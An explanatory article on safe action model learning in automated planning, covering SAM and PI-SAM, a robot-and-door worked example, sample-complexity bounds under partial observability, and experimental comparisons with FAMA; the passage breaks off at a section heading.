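# Safe Action Model Learning under Partial Observability, Stochastic Effects and Multiple Agents

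## What is a safe action model, and how is one learned from complete records?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. A planning program, or planner, needs an action model, which describes what each action requires and what it changes. Action models are usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) or its simpler ancestor, STRIPS. Writing one by hand is hard, so researchers have tried since the 1990s to learn them from records of past behaviour. Most learned models are approximations, so a plan made with one may include an action that is impossible or has unexpected effects. The agent then has to notice the failure and plan again.

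Safe action model learning is meant for agents that cannot risk this. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) gave the example of tiny medical robots that deliver a drug inside a human body. Such robots probably cannot replan and should not fail. The learner receives records of earlier successful executions, perhaps steered by a human operator, and outputs an action model restrictive enough that every plan made with it also works in the real domain. Juba, Le and Stern (2021) generalised the method in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, under the name Safe Action Model (SAM) learning. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) recounts that most research of the previous two decades dealt with incomplete or noisy records, while SAM learning returned to complete ones to make it possible to prove properties of the learned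 model.

### A robot, a key and a door

An example world contains a robot, a room with a locked door, and a key within the robot's reach. A sensor on the door frame switches on a lamp whenever the door opens. Four fluents, which are facts that can be true or false at any moment, describe this world: has-key, door-open, inside (the robot is in the room) and light-on. A literal is a fluent or its negation, so the four fluents give eight literals. A state contains one literal for each fluent, so there are 16 possible states.

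The robot has three actions. Each has preconditions, the literals that must hold before it, and effects, the literals that hold after it:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| take-key | ¬has-key | has-key |
| open-door | has-key, ¬door-open | door-open, light-on |
| enter | door-open, ¬inside | inside |

An action a is applicable in a state s if s contains all of its preconditions, written pre(a) ⊆ s. Applying it gives the state

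a(s) = eff(a) ∪ {l ∈ s : ¬l ∉ eff(a)},

that is, the effects together with every old literal that no effect contradicts. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable when its turn comes, that ends in a state containing the goal. If the robot starts outside a shut door without the key, then take-key, open-door, enter is a plan for the goal "inside". Executing it leaves a trace, an alternating sequence of states and actions (here four states and three actions). Each step of a trace is a transition ⟨s, a, s′⟩: the state before, the action, and the state after.

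The learner receives traces. It never receives the table.

### What safety demands

Write M* for the real action model and M for a learned one. M is safe if, for every state s and every action a,

pre_M(a) ⊆ s implies that pre_M*(a) ⊆ s and a_M(s) = a_M*(s).

So whenever the learned model permits an action, the real domain permits it too, and the next state is exactly the predicted one. A plan made with the model therefore also works in the real domain. Its first action leads to the state for which the planner chose the second action, so that action works too, and so on to the goal.

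Every action that a safe model permits will work as predicted, but the model may also forbid actions that would have worked. A model that forbids every action is therefore safe but useless. "Safe" means that the predictions are reliable, not that the outcomes are harmless. Juba (2024) notes in *Action Model Learning Guarantees* that further requirements can be imposed during planning. If the planner rejects every plan that puts the robot inside the room in the dark, no real execution will put it there either, because the real states match the predicted ones.

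Consistency with the traces is a weaker property than safety. A model with all the right effects but no preconditions is consistent with every trace the real domain could produce, since the recorded actions did have those effects, yet it lets the robot open the door without the key. Juba and colleagues use a similar case to distinguish SAM from earlier learners such as FAMA, a leading algorithm that returns a model consistent with its traces but does not guarantee that the model's plans will work. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* computes the version space, the set of all consistent models. If the traces are complete and correct, the real model is in that set, but the traces do not identify which member it is. A safe learner therefore has to return a model whose plans work whichever member is the real one.

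For preconditions this has a severe consequence. Traces contain only actions that succeeded. A success can show that a literal is not a precondition, because the action worked without it, but no number of successes can show that a literal is one. Stern and Juba express this as a pair of bounds,

∅ ⊆ pre(a) ⊆ the intersection of all states in which the traces apply a,

and the lower bound stays at the empty set however many traces arrive. Suppose the robot has only ever opened the door with the lamp already lit. Perhaps opening requires light, perhaps it does not. Someone could settle the matter by trying it in the dark, but an action that may fail is precisely what this setting rules out. The only safe choice is the upper bound, which means treating every literal that has always been present as if it were required.

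Learners that are allowed to experiment can learn from failed actions as well as successful ones. *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* (Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues, 2026) presents NOAM, which does this in domains with numeric quantities. NOAM maintains a cautious model, as SAM does, but adds an optimistic one to guide its exploration.

### The three rules

SAM draws three inferences from a transition ⟨s, a, s′⟩:

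- Not a precondition: if a literal is absent from s, it is not a precondition of a.
- Not an effect: if a literal is absent from s′, it is not an effect of a.
- Must be an effect: if a literal is in s′ but not in s, it is an effect of a.

All three restate what it means for a model to fit the data. Preconditions hold before the action, effects hold after it, and nothing changes except through an effect.

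SAM starts from the most restrictive model, in which every action has no effects and has all literals, meaning each fluent and its negation, as preconditions. No state can satisfy these preconditions, so an action that never occurs in the traces remains unusable. SAM then goes through the transitions once, deleting preconditions by the "not a precondition" rule and adding effects by the "must be an effect" rule. The safety argument also depends on the "not an effect" rule, which needs no separate step because the list of effects starts empty.

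Here is what happens to open-door over three transitions. The first two come from full runs of the three-action plan, one starting with the lamp lit and the other in the dark. The third comes from a trace that starts with the robot shut in the dark room, holding the key.

| State before open-door | State after | Learned preconditions | Learned effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, light-on | has-key, door-open, ¬inside, light-on | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, light-on | door-open |
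| has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, ¬light-on | has-key, door-open, ¬inside, light-on | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside | door-open, light-on |
| has-key, ¬door-open, inside, ¬light-on | has-key, door-open, inside, light-on | has-key, ¬door-open | door-open, light-on |

The first transition cuts the eight preconditions to four and reveals one effect. SAM misses another effect of the real action, light-on, because the lamp was already lit. This omission is harmless because light-on is still a learned precondition. The learned model therefore permits open-door only when the lamp is lit, and in those states the lamp is lit afterwards under both the learned model and the real one. When SAM processes the transition that starts in the dark, it removes light-on from the preconditions and adds it to the effects in the same step.

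The timing in the example holds in general. SAM removes a literal from the preconditions only when some transition has it false before the action, and the same transition shows whether the literal is an effect, since it is one only if it is true afterwards. An effect that SAM has not yet found must therefore have held before the action in every recorded transition, so it is still among the preconditions. Wherever the learned model permits the action, the missing effect is already true. The safety proof by Juba and colleagues consists of this argument plus an induction over the transitions, which shows that the learned preconditions always include the real ones and that the learned effects never go beyond the real ones.

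After two transitions the model was safe but too strict. Every recorded opening had taken place from outside, so a robot shut in the room with the key could not plan to open the door. The last transition removes that restriction, and the learned open-door now equals the real one, so further traces will never change it. The learner cannot tell this from the traces, however, because has-key and ¬door-open, though real preconditions, could also be facts that just happened to hold in every opening recorded so far.

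SAM does worse on the action enter. In both recorded entries the robot was carrying the key and the lamp was on, so SAM lists has-key and light-on among the action's preconditions, though neither is one. Juba and colleagues prove that no safe learner could do better on the same traces. If a literal was true every time the action occurred, some model consistent with the traces has it as a real precondition, and that model might be the correct one. A learner that dropped the literal would therefore risk producing plans that fail. In this sense SAM returns the strongest safe model, the one that permits the most plans while remaining provably safe given the traces.

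### How many traces are enough

The superfluous preconditions can stop the planner from solving a problem that has a solution. Suppose the door is open and the robot is outside without the key. In reality it can walk in. In the learned model, however, enter requires the key, and take-key requires a shut door because the door was shut every time take-key was recorded. No action shuts the door, so the planner finds no plan.

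No finite number of traces can guarantee that all such gaps disappear, since an action may never appear, or may appear only in a narrow range of states. Stern and Juba therefore settled for a statistical target based on Valiant's theory of learning. They assume that problems come from a fixed, unknown probability distribution, and that the traces record a competent planner solving each one. Approximate completeness means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training traces, the learned model can solve all but a fraction ε of new problems from the same distribution. If doors are often left open in those problems, the traces will soon include some open doors, and the learner will drop the superfluous preconditions of enter. If open doors are rare, the model may keep those preconditions, but they will make it fail on few problems.

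For a domain with |A| actions and |F| fluents, the theorem of Juba and colleagues comes down to this number of traces:

m ≥ (1/ε)(2 ln 3 · |A||F| + ln 1/δ).

The first term comes from the number of models that SAM might return. For each action and fluent, the preconditions can contain the fluent, its negation or neither, and so can the effects. That gives nine possibilities per pair and 3^(2|A||F|) models in all, whose logarithm is 2 ln 3 · |A||F|.

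The rest of the bound comes from limiting the probability that SAM returns an inadequate model. A model is inadequate if more than a fraction ε of traces contain an action that the model would have forbidden at that point. SAM can return such a model only if none of its m training traces contains such an action, because a single one would have made SAM delete the precondition that forbids it. For any given inadequate model, this happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Summing over all the models, the probability that SAM returns an inadequate one is at most 3^(2|A||F|) · e^(−εm). Setting this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound, with a factor of 1/ε and a ln 1/δ term that allows for an unlucky sample.

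A model that is both safe and adequate allows at least one plan that solves each new problem, for all but a fraction ε of problems. In these cases, the plan that the competent planner would have used is legal in the learned model, and safety ensures that it passes through the same states as in the real environment, so it reaches the goal. The learner's own planner may find a different plan.

With 5 actions, 20 fluents, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first term is 2 × 1.0986 × 100 ≈ 219.7 and the second is ln 20 ≈ 3.0. Their sum divided by 0.1 is about 2,230 traces. Nearly all of that pays for the number of candidate models. Making δ a hundred times smaller adds only 46 traces, whereas halving ε doubles the total, and so, almost exactly, does doubling the number of fluents or actions. (The original analysis by Stern and Juba grew slightly faster than linearly in the number of actions, because it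 bounded separately the chance that a useful action is missing from every trace.)

These worst-case figures cover every possible domain of the given size and every distribution of problems. SAM needed much less data on benchmarks. On twelve domains from the International Planning Competition, Juba and colleagues fed SAM one transition at a time until its model matched the real one. One trace was enough in every domain except Parking, which took two. On the largest version of a floor-painting problem, SAM needed 16 transitions and FAMA needed 52. The experimenters knew when to stop because they had the real model to compare against, which a user would not have, and they picked domains that suit the basic algorithm. The results still suggest that a few varied traces are much more useful than the formula implies. There is little room to improve the formula in the worst case, because *Safe Learning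 of Multi-Agent Action Models from Concurrent Joint Action Observations* (Mordoch, Karat and colleagues, 2026) proves that SAM's sample complexity is optimal.

The guarantee covers plans that the planner finds, but a failure to find one does not prove that none exists. Suppose that 90% of the problems in the source are solvable and that the planner, using the learned model, misses 10% of those. It then solves 81% of all problems and finds no plan for the other 19%. Solvable problems make up 9 of those 19 percentage points, so nearly half of the failures are on problems that have a solution. If the planner misses only 1% of the solvable problems (ε = 0.01), that share falls to about 8%. Stern and Juba derive the general relation. They also note that if the planner behind the traces was itself limited, the learner's completeness holds only relative to what that planner could solve.

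### Parameters, and what the rules take for granted

Planning languages normally write actions and fluents with parameters, which is called lifted form. For example, the action open-door(robot, door, key) stands for every combination of a particular robot, door and key, and each combination is called a grounding. All groundings share the same preconditions and effects, so the learner can apply what it learns from a trace of one robot opening one door to every other robot and door, including those that appear in no trace.

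The bound then counts the ways of matching a fluent's parameters to an action's parameters, so it does not depend on the number of objects. In Juba and colleagues' example, a small delivery domain with three actions (move, load and unload), ε = δ = 0.05 requires 324 traces regardless of the number of locations. The basic algorithm needs each parameter of a recorded action to stand for a different object. If the same object fills two parameters and a fact about it becomes true, the effect could belong to either parameter. An extended version of SAM handles such cases by permitting the action only where the ambiguity makes no difference.

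So far, preconditions and effects have been plain lists of literals, all of which must hold. The same scheme can also handle preconditions that are lists of alternatives, such as "has the key or the door is unlocked", but it then needs many more traces. With up to k literals per alternative, Juba and colleagues estimate that the first term of the bound is raised to the k-th power.

SAM's other assumptions, about the records and the world behind them, are harder to give up. One is that every state in a trace is complete. Suppose a recorder captures that the lamp is dark before open-door but misses its value afterwards. Light-on is still not a precondition, but Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, show that the "not a precondition" rule no longer justifies deleting it from the learned model's preconditions. If it were deleted, the model would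 permit open-door in the dark without determining whether the lamp comes on.

SAM also assumes that an action always has the same effects. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, point out that random outcomes break the "not an effect" rule. If a worn sensor lights the lamp nine times in ten, one dark transition would make SAM rule out light-on as an effect, and safety in the strict sense is then impossible.

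SAM also assumes that one agent acts at a time. Mordoch and colleagues explain that the "must be an effect" rule fails when several agents act in the same step. If one robot opens the door while another presses a switch and the lamp comes on, the transition shows that at least one of the two actions lit the lamp, but not which one or whether both did.

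## How can a learner stay safe when some values are missing from the traces?

SAM needs a value for every fluent in every recorded state, but real recordings have gaps. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that picks up a block while its gripper is outside the camera's view. The images may then not show that the robot is holding the block, which is the action's main effect. Le and colleagues extended SAM to incomplete records with Partial Information SAM (PI-SAM). PI-SAM gives the same safety guarantee as SAM and outputs the same kind of model, which any classical planner can use.

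### What masking means

A fluent is masked in a recorded state when its value is missing, which Le and colleagues mark with a question mark. They treat every incomplete trace as a complete one that has passed through a masking function. If T is the complete trace and O(T) the masked one, then:

- O(T) contains the same actions as T, in the same order;
- O(T) has as many states as T;
- every value that remains in O(T) is the value in T.

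So the traces may be missing values, but they include every action and step, and every recorded value is correct. A log that records "false" whenever a sensor gives no reading violates the last condition, because that value may be wrong. Le and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable in video games and other digital settings, and in warehouses with reliable sensors.

The idea has a precedent in Michael's *Learning from Partial Observations*, a machine learning paper that modelled missing data as the result of a random masking process. The simplest masking function hides each value independently with a fixed probability, but the definition does not require the gaps to be random. A masking function may hide the lamp's value exactly when the lamp has just come on. A gripper that moves out of the image during every pick-up would produce gaps of this kind.

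Values are missing only from the training traces, and each new problem still comes with a complete initial state. Since a safe model predicts every later state exactly, the robot can carry out its plan without observing anything along the way.

### Why half an observation is dangerous

Suppose the learner has a single transition for open-door. The robot stands outside in the dark with the key, and the recorder misses the lamp afterwards:

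| | has-key | door-open | inside | light-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before open-door | true | false | false | false |
| After open-door | true | true | false | ? |

The lamp was dark and the action worked, so light-on cannot be a precondition, and SAM would delete it. SAM would add light-on as an effect only if the trace showed the lamp lit afterwards, and that value is missing. It would therefore return a model in which open-door requires has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside and ¬light-on, and has door-open as its only effect.

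This model permits the robot to open the door in the dark and predicts that the lamp will stay off, but in the real domain the lamp comes on. If the goal is an open door with the lamp off, the planner will return the one-step plan open-door, and the light will ruin any undeveloped film in the room.

The inference about the precondition was correct, but deleting the precondition was unsafe because, in SAM, that precondition keeps an undiscovered effect harmless.

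Adding light-on to the effects as a precaution would not help either. If the sensor on the door frame were not connected to the lamp, the model would wrongly predict that the light comes on. A classical action model has to predict one value for the lamp, and this transition is compatible with both on and off.

Other methods estimate the missing values. Michael shows that a learner whose hypotheses only have to agree with the observed values can recover hidden ones to a certain accuracy. Kikaj and colleagues use earlier and later images, the actions and a full description of the final state to constrain what the camera missed, and their system learns probabilities for the role each fact plays in each action. Such estimates may often be right, but a safe learner's model has to make correct predictions in every domain that could have produced the traces.

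### How PI-SAM works

PI-SAM avoids the trap by updating a fluent only when its value is present on both sides of the action:

1. Start from the same model as SAM, in which every action has all literals as preconditions and no effects.
2. Go through the transitions ⟨s, a, s′⟩. For each fluent, check whether both s and s′ contain its value. If either value is missing, skip this fluent in this transition.
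3. Otherwise, take the literal ℓ of this fluent that is false in s, and delete it from the preconditions of a.
4. If ℓ is true in s′, add it to the effects of a.

When a value is missing, PI-SAM skips only the affected fluent and can still learn from the rest of the transition. With 20 fluents, a transition contains 40 values, because each fluent has one value before the action and one after. If the recorder loses each value independently with probability 10%, only about 1.5% of transitions are complete (0.9⁴⁰), so a learner that discarded every incomplete transition would have very little data. Any given fluent, however, has both values in 81% of transitions.

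SAM's safety argument also applies to PI-SAM because SAM learns about each fluent separately. What it learns about light-on, for example, depends only on the recorded values of light-on. For each action and fluent, PI-SAM therefore learns what SAM would learn from only the transitions in which that fluent is visible before and after the action. Leaving out the other transitions doesn't affect safety, because SAM is safe on any set of correct transitions, however small.

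Le and colleagues therefore rely on Stern and Juba's proof for complete traces. The key step in that proof is that any effect the learner has not yet found is still among the preconditions. This step still holds when values are missing, because PI-SAM deletes a literal from the preconditions only when the literal's value after the action is also observed.

This argument makes no assumption about why values are missing. For example, the recorder described earlier hides the lamp's value whenever the lamp has just come on. When the traces show the lamp's value both before and after open-door, the lamp is therefore lit both times. A learner that treated these cases as representative would conclude that opening the door never affects the lamp. PI-SAM also lists no effect on the lamp, but it keeps light-on as a precondition. Its model therefore permits open-door only when the lamp is already on,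 so leaving out the effect is harmless.

The running time is O(Σₐ |T(a)| · |F|), where T(a) is the set of transitions with action a and F is the set of fluents. This is the total number of transitions times the number of fluents, so a thousand transitions over 20 fluents require 20,000 checks. Masking adds only the test for a question mark. A learner that instead tried every way of filling the gaps would face 2ᵏ possibilities for k masked values, which is more than a trillion for 40 of them.

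Le and colleagues compared PI-SAM with FAMA, the earlier learner without a safety guarantee, on randomly masked traces from ten planning-competition domains. They measured what share of the transitions allowed by each learned model are also allowed in the real domain. For PI-SAM, the share was 100% in every domain, as expected from the proof. For FAMA, it was below 100% in seven domains under lighter masking and in eight under heavier masking, with a low of 77% in a transport domain.

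More data did not reliably help FAMA. On a block-stacking domain, its share was 90% with three traces, 87% with five and 90% with seven. PI-SAM cannot get worse with more traces, because it only deletes superfluous preconditions and adds real effects. PI-SAM was also faster. On the heavily masked traces, it took between 15 and 53 seconds, while FAMA reached the 60-second time limit in six of the ten domains.

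### Four masked openings of the door

The next table shows how PI-SAM learns from four transitions for open-door. Each cell gives the value before and after the action, with T for true and F for false. The last two columns list what PI-SAM has learned at that point.

| | has-key | door-open | inside | light-on | Learned preconditions | Learned effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T → T | F → T | F → F | F → ? | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, light-on, ¬light-on | door-open |
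| 2 | T → T | F → ? | T → ? | ? → T | (no change) | (no change) |
| 3 | ? → T | F → T | ? → T | T → T | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside, light-on | door-open |
| 4 | T → ? | ? → T | F → ? | F → T | has-key, ¬door-open, ¬inside | door-open, light-on |

SAM went wrong on transition 1. PI-SAM updates three fluents from it and skips the lamp, so light-on and ¬light-on both remain preconditions. No state contains both, so open-door is still unusable. With complete states, one transition is enough to make an action usable in at least one state. When values are missing, PI-SAM needs to observe every fluent both before and after the action in at least one transition, though it can be a different transition for each fluent.

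In transition 2, only has-key is observed both before and after the action, and its values add nothing new. Transition 3 is the first in which light-on is observed both before and after, so PI-SAM deletes ¬light-on from the preconditions. The model now permits open-door for the first time, but only when the lamp is lit. In transition 4 the lamp comes on, so PI-SAM deletes light-on from the preconditions and adds it to the effects.

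The learned effects now match the real ones, but the learned action still has the spurious precondition ¬inside. A robot shut in the room with the key therefore cannot plan to open the door. If nothing had been masked, SAM would have learned the real open-door action by the third of these transitions.

PI-SAM uses 14 of the 23 values recorded in the four transitions. It ignores the other nine because the other value in each pair is missing. Most of these nine would not have changed the final model, but two of them together would have removed the spurious precondition ¬inside. In transition 2 the robot is inside before it opens the door, so the action does not require ¬inside. In transition 3 the robot is inside afterwards, so ¬inside is not an effect of the action either, and deleting the precondition could not hide an unseen effect.

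PI-SAM misses this because it never combines half of one pair with half of another, so the robot needs a trace that records it as inside both before and after it opens the door. Le and colleagues developed a second algorithm, EPI-SAM, that combines halves of different pairs and also reasons across several steps of a trace.

### When the recorder never captures a fluent

Suppose the recorder is not connected to the lamp, so light-on is masked in every state of every trace. PI-SAM then keeps both light-on and ¬light-on as preconditions of every action, so its model permits no actions. Le and colleagues point out that no safe learner could do better, because one cannot tell from the traces whether an action requires light-on, its negation or neither.

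If the traces never show whether the lamp is lit, the only safe model is one that forbids every action. With every gap filled with "true", the traces are compatible with a domain in which every action requires the lamp to be lit and no action changes it. With every gap filled with "false", they are compatible with a domain in which every action requires it to be unlit. Either domain could be the real one, so a safe model can allow an action only in a state where both domains allow it. No such state exists, because the first domain forbids every action when the lamp is unlit and the second forbids every action when it is lit. Further traces will not change this if they hide the same fluent.

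One such fluent is enough to stop PI-SAM from learning usable actions, even if it is irrelevant to the task and the recorder captures all the others perfectly. A person could delete light-on from the domain description, and PI-SAM would then learn usable actions from the remaining fluents. But the safety of the resulting plans would depend on that person being right that the lamp does not matter, which nobody can confirm from the traces.

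Some research on action models uses traces that always omit the same facts. *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States* (2025) begins with a sliding-tile puzzle whose traces give the positions of the tiles but not of the blank. Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner (2026), in *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information*, go further and recover some kinds of facts that no trace shows.

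The method of Gösgens and colleagues assumes that an action never makes true a fact that is already true, or false a fact that is already false. Under this assumption, a learner can infer information about hidden facts from the order of the actions. For example, if an agent moves into the same cell twice, it must have moved somewhere else in between, so the learner can work out that the agent has a position without ever observing one. They prove that, under stated conditions, the learned domain is equivalent to the real one.

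That result is consistent with the impossibility argument, because the equivalence depends on a sufficiently rich set of traces, whereas PI-SAM's safety holds for any set, even a single trace. Also, a hidden fluent that every action requires and none changes cannot be inferred from the order of the actions. If it was true throughout the training traces and is false in a new problem, the robot's first action will fail.

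Guaranteeing that a safe learner will eventually become useful therefore requires some limit on missing values. Le and colleagues assume bounded concealment, which means that whenever a literal that an action does not require is false before the action, the trace includes its value both before and after the action with at least a fixed probability η.

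## How many more traces does missing information cost?

Le and colleagues state bounded concealment only for literals that are false before an action and are not preconditions of it. In traces of successful actions, the second condition excludes nothing, because an action cannot succeed while one of its preconditions is false. Every fluent also has exactly one false literal in each state. For a lamp, this is light-on when the lamp is dark and ¬light-on when it is lit. The definition therefore means that each time the agent acts, any given fluent must have a probability of at least η of being recorded both before and after the action, whatever the fluent's value.

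The assumption comes from a theory of learning with missing data. Michael (2010), in *Partial observability and learnability*, studied agents that learn rules for predicting what they have not sensed. An agent keeps a rule as long as no observed value contradicts it. When many values are missing, the counterexamples to a false rule can stay hidden, so the rules the agent keeps are less accurate than they look. Michael proved that this loss of accuracy is, in a defined sense, unavoidable, and that it depends on how adversarially the masking hides information. Juba (2019), in *Query-driven PAC-Learning for Reasoning*, restates the result quantitatively. If each failure of a rule has a probability of at least η of appearing in the data, a rule that fails in more than a fraction ε of cases will visibly fail in at least a fraction ηε of all cases.

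A superfluous precondition is a false rule of this kind. For example, the rule "Whenever the robot opens the door, the lamp is on" stays in the learned model until a trace contradicts it. PI-SAM remains safe when counterexamples are hidden, but its model can solve fewer problems. The definition requires both values because PI-SAM, unlike Michael's agent, needs more than a visible counterexample to drop a rule.

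### SAM's bound, divided by η

Under η-bounded concealment, Le and colleagues prove that PI-SAM is approximately complete given

m ≥ (1/(εη))(2 ln 3 · |A||F| + ln 1/δ)

traces. If every pair of values has a one in four chance of being visible, PI-SAM needs four times as many traces as SAM does with complete records.

The proof uses a slightly wider notion of adequacy than the one for SAM. A model is ε-adequate if at most a fraction ε of traces contain a transition in which the model forbids the action or a literal becomes true that the model does not list as an effect. If a model is not ε-adequate, more than a fraction ε of traces contain such a transition. In both cases the literal concerned was false before the action, so bounded concealment applies, and with probability at least η the trace shows the fluent both before and after the action. PI-SAM then deletes the precondition or adds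 the effect. Since it never restores a precondition or removes an effect, it can no longer return the inadequate model.

Each trace thus eliminates the model with probability at least εη, where a complete trace would do so with probability at least ε. The rest of SAM's proof carries over with εη in place of ε. (PI-SAM can keep both a fluent and its negation as preconditions, which the earlier count of nine combinations per action and fluent did not list. Only eight combinations can actually arise, however, so the count is still large enough.)

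Solving the bound for ε also shows what a fixed number of traces guarantees. In the domain with 5 actions and 20 fluents, 2,230 traces limit failures to 10% of problems when records are complete, but only to 20% if η is 0.5. If η is 0.09, the formula gives an ε above 1, so it guarantees nothing.

No method can avoid the factor 1/η in the simpler task of checking a single rule. Ge and Juba (2026), in *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning*, consider a learner that must distinguish a rule that always holds from one that fails in more than a fraction ε of cases, with an error probability of at most δ. If the masking is as severe as η allows and ηε is at most one half, the learner needs at least ln(1/(2δ))/(2ηε) examples. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 12 examples when η is 1 and about 1,150 when η is 0.01. PI-SAM's numbers are much larger because it has to get the preconditions and effects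 of a whole domain right, not just one rule. The theorem covers logical rules, not action models, but a learner that has to discard a superfluous precondition faces much the same problem, so there is probably little hope of removing 1/η from PI-SAM's bound.

Before PI-SAM, *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2014) described an efficient way to learn action models from partial observations. Its learner tracks the exact set of models consistent with the agent's observations, and the number of traces it needs to converge is polynomial in the number of domain features. PI-SAM's bound is linear in the number of fluents, but its target is weaker because it allows failure on a fraction ε of problems.

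### How η depends on the recorder

Suppose that the recorder captures each value independently with probability p. PI-SAM needs two values, one before the action and one after, so η = p². The number of fluents does not enter into this, because PI-SAM never needs to see two fluents at once. For 5 actions, 20 fluents, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

| Probability p of capturing a value | η = p² | Traces |
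|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 2,230 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | about 2,750 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | about 8,900 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | about 24,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | about 222,700 |

The number of traces needed therefore rises by less than a quarter when the recorder misses one value in ten, but by a factor of 100 when it misses nine in ten.

η depends on which values are captured as well as how many. If a lamp sensor misses each value independently with probability 0.5, η is 0.25. If the sensor works throughout half of the traces and fails throughout the others, the two values of a pair go missing together, and η is 0.5. A sensor that reports at every second step also captures half of the values, but never a complete pair, so η is 0 and PI-SAM learns nothing about the lamp.

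The formula for independent masking in the paper by Le and colleagues contains an error. They write α for the probability that a value is masked and then give η as α², but both values have to escape masking, so the correct expression is (1 − α)². With α = 0.1, the printed formula gives η = 0.01 and the correct one gives 0.81. In their experiments, the text calls η the masking probability, but it behaves as the probability of observing a value, which is p in the table above, because the results list full observability as η = 1.0 and PI-SAM needs fewer transitions as η rises. Their "η = 0.3" thus corresponds to an η of 0.09 in the theorem.

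### Does the cost grow as predicted?

Le and colleagues measured the cost on problems from the International Planning Competition. They generated problems, solved them with the real action model and a standard planner, and masked the resulting traces at random. They then counted how many transitions the learner needed to get the preconditions right, using SAM for complete traces and PI-SAM for masked ones:

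| Domain | Complete traces | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi | 1 | 10 | 95 |
| N-puzzle | 1 | 9 | 92 |
| Ferry | 4 | 42 | 355 |
| Gripper | 5 | 51 | 476 |
| Sokoban | 6 | 55 | 563 |

If the number of traces needed is proportional to 1/p², it should rise by a factor of about 11 at p = 0.3 and 100 at p = 0.1. The measured factors are between 9 and 10.5 at p = 0.3 and between 89 and 95 at p = 0.1.

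Le and colleagues conclude that their bound is tight. The results support the dependence on η, at least for random masking in five small domains, but not the bound's absolute size. Even the 563 transitions in Sokoban amount to only about 20 traces of average length, while the formula typically gives thousands.

The fit is also a little closer than independent masking should produce. One complete transition is enough in Hanoi, so with masked traces PI-SAM must observe every relevant fluent on both sides of the action at least once. At p = 0.1, this should take on average roughly 100 transitions for one fluent, 150 for two and 290 for ten. Moving a disc involves several fluents, yet PI-SAM needed only 95 transitions. One possible explanation is that the masking hid whole states at a time, so that all fluents became visible together. The paper's statement that the experimenters "masked some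 states" supports this, but its definition of random masking hides each fluent independently.

### PI-SAM against FAMA

In the ten-domain comparison with FAMA, Le and colleagues added training traces until FAMA's scores began to fall or it reached its 60-second limit. This took one to six traces at p = 0.3 and one to ten at p = 0.1. They then tested the learned models on three new traces per domain and averaged the results over three runs.

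Precision is the share of transitions the learned model permits that are really possible, and it was always 100% for PI-SAM. Recall is the share of really possible transitions that the model permits. The table gives the scores for preconditions in four of the domains. EPI-SAM* is a simplified version of EPI-SAM that is not itself safe. Le and colleagues used it because EPI-SAM does not output an ordinary action model that they could score this way.

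| Domain | p | FAMA precision | FAMA recall | PI-SAM recall | EPI-SAM* recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Blocks | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Ferry | 0.3 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ferry | 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Floortile | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Floortile | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Transport | 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
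| Transport | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Although PI-SAM is cautious about which transitions it permits, its recall at p = 0.3 was at least as high as FAMA's in all ten domains. At p = 0.1, its recall was higher in two domains, lower in three and equal in five. FAMA's largest lead was in Ferry, where its model permitted every possible transition, but a fifth of the transitions it permitted were impossible.

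EPI-SAM* improved on PI-SAM's recall for preconditions by at most three percentage points. Since EPI-SAM can draw every inference that EPI-SAM* draws, Le and colleagues treat EPI-SAM*'s scores as a lower bound on EPI-SAM's.

Stopping at FAMA's best point probably understates what PI-SAM can do. On Blocks at p = 0.3, PI-SAM's precondition recall rose from 0.90 with three traces to 0.92 with five and 0.93 with seven. FAMA's fell from 0.90 to 0.88 and then returned to 0.90.

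Three test traces contain between 60 and 165 transitions, depending on the domain. They are enough to show that FAMA's models permit impossible actions, since that takes only one example, but three problems are too few to estimate reliably how many new problems a model can solve. A model that handled all three perfectly could still fail on up to 63% of problems at the 95% confidence level (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

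Recall is also a poor predictor of the share of problems that can be solved with the learned model. On Blocks at p = 0.1, PI-SAM's model forbade 17% of the possible transitions, and the average trace has 30 steps. If the forbidden transitions were spread evenly, hardly any of the original plans would be legal in the learned model, though the planner might find others. Approximate completeness concerns this share of solvable problems, which Le and colleagues did not measure.

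These results warrant caution for two more reasons. Measuring precision requires examples of impossible actions, which a trace of a successful plan does not contain, and the paper does not explain where these examples came from. The results at p = 0.1 also disagree with the transition counts above. In this comparison, PI-SAM reached perfect precision and recall in Hanoi with one trace, averaging 31 steps, whereas the other experiment required 95 transitions. In Sokoban, five traces with about 140 transitions in total were enough, compared with 563 transitions in the other experiment. The paper does not explain the gap.

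### When the recorder hides the wrong values

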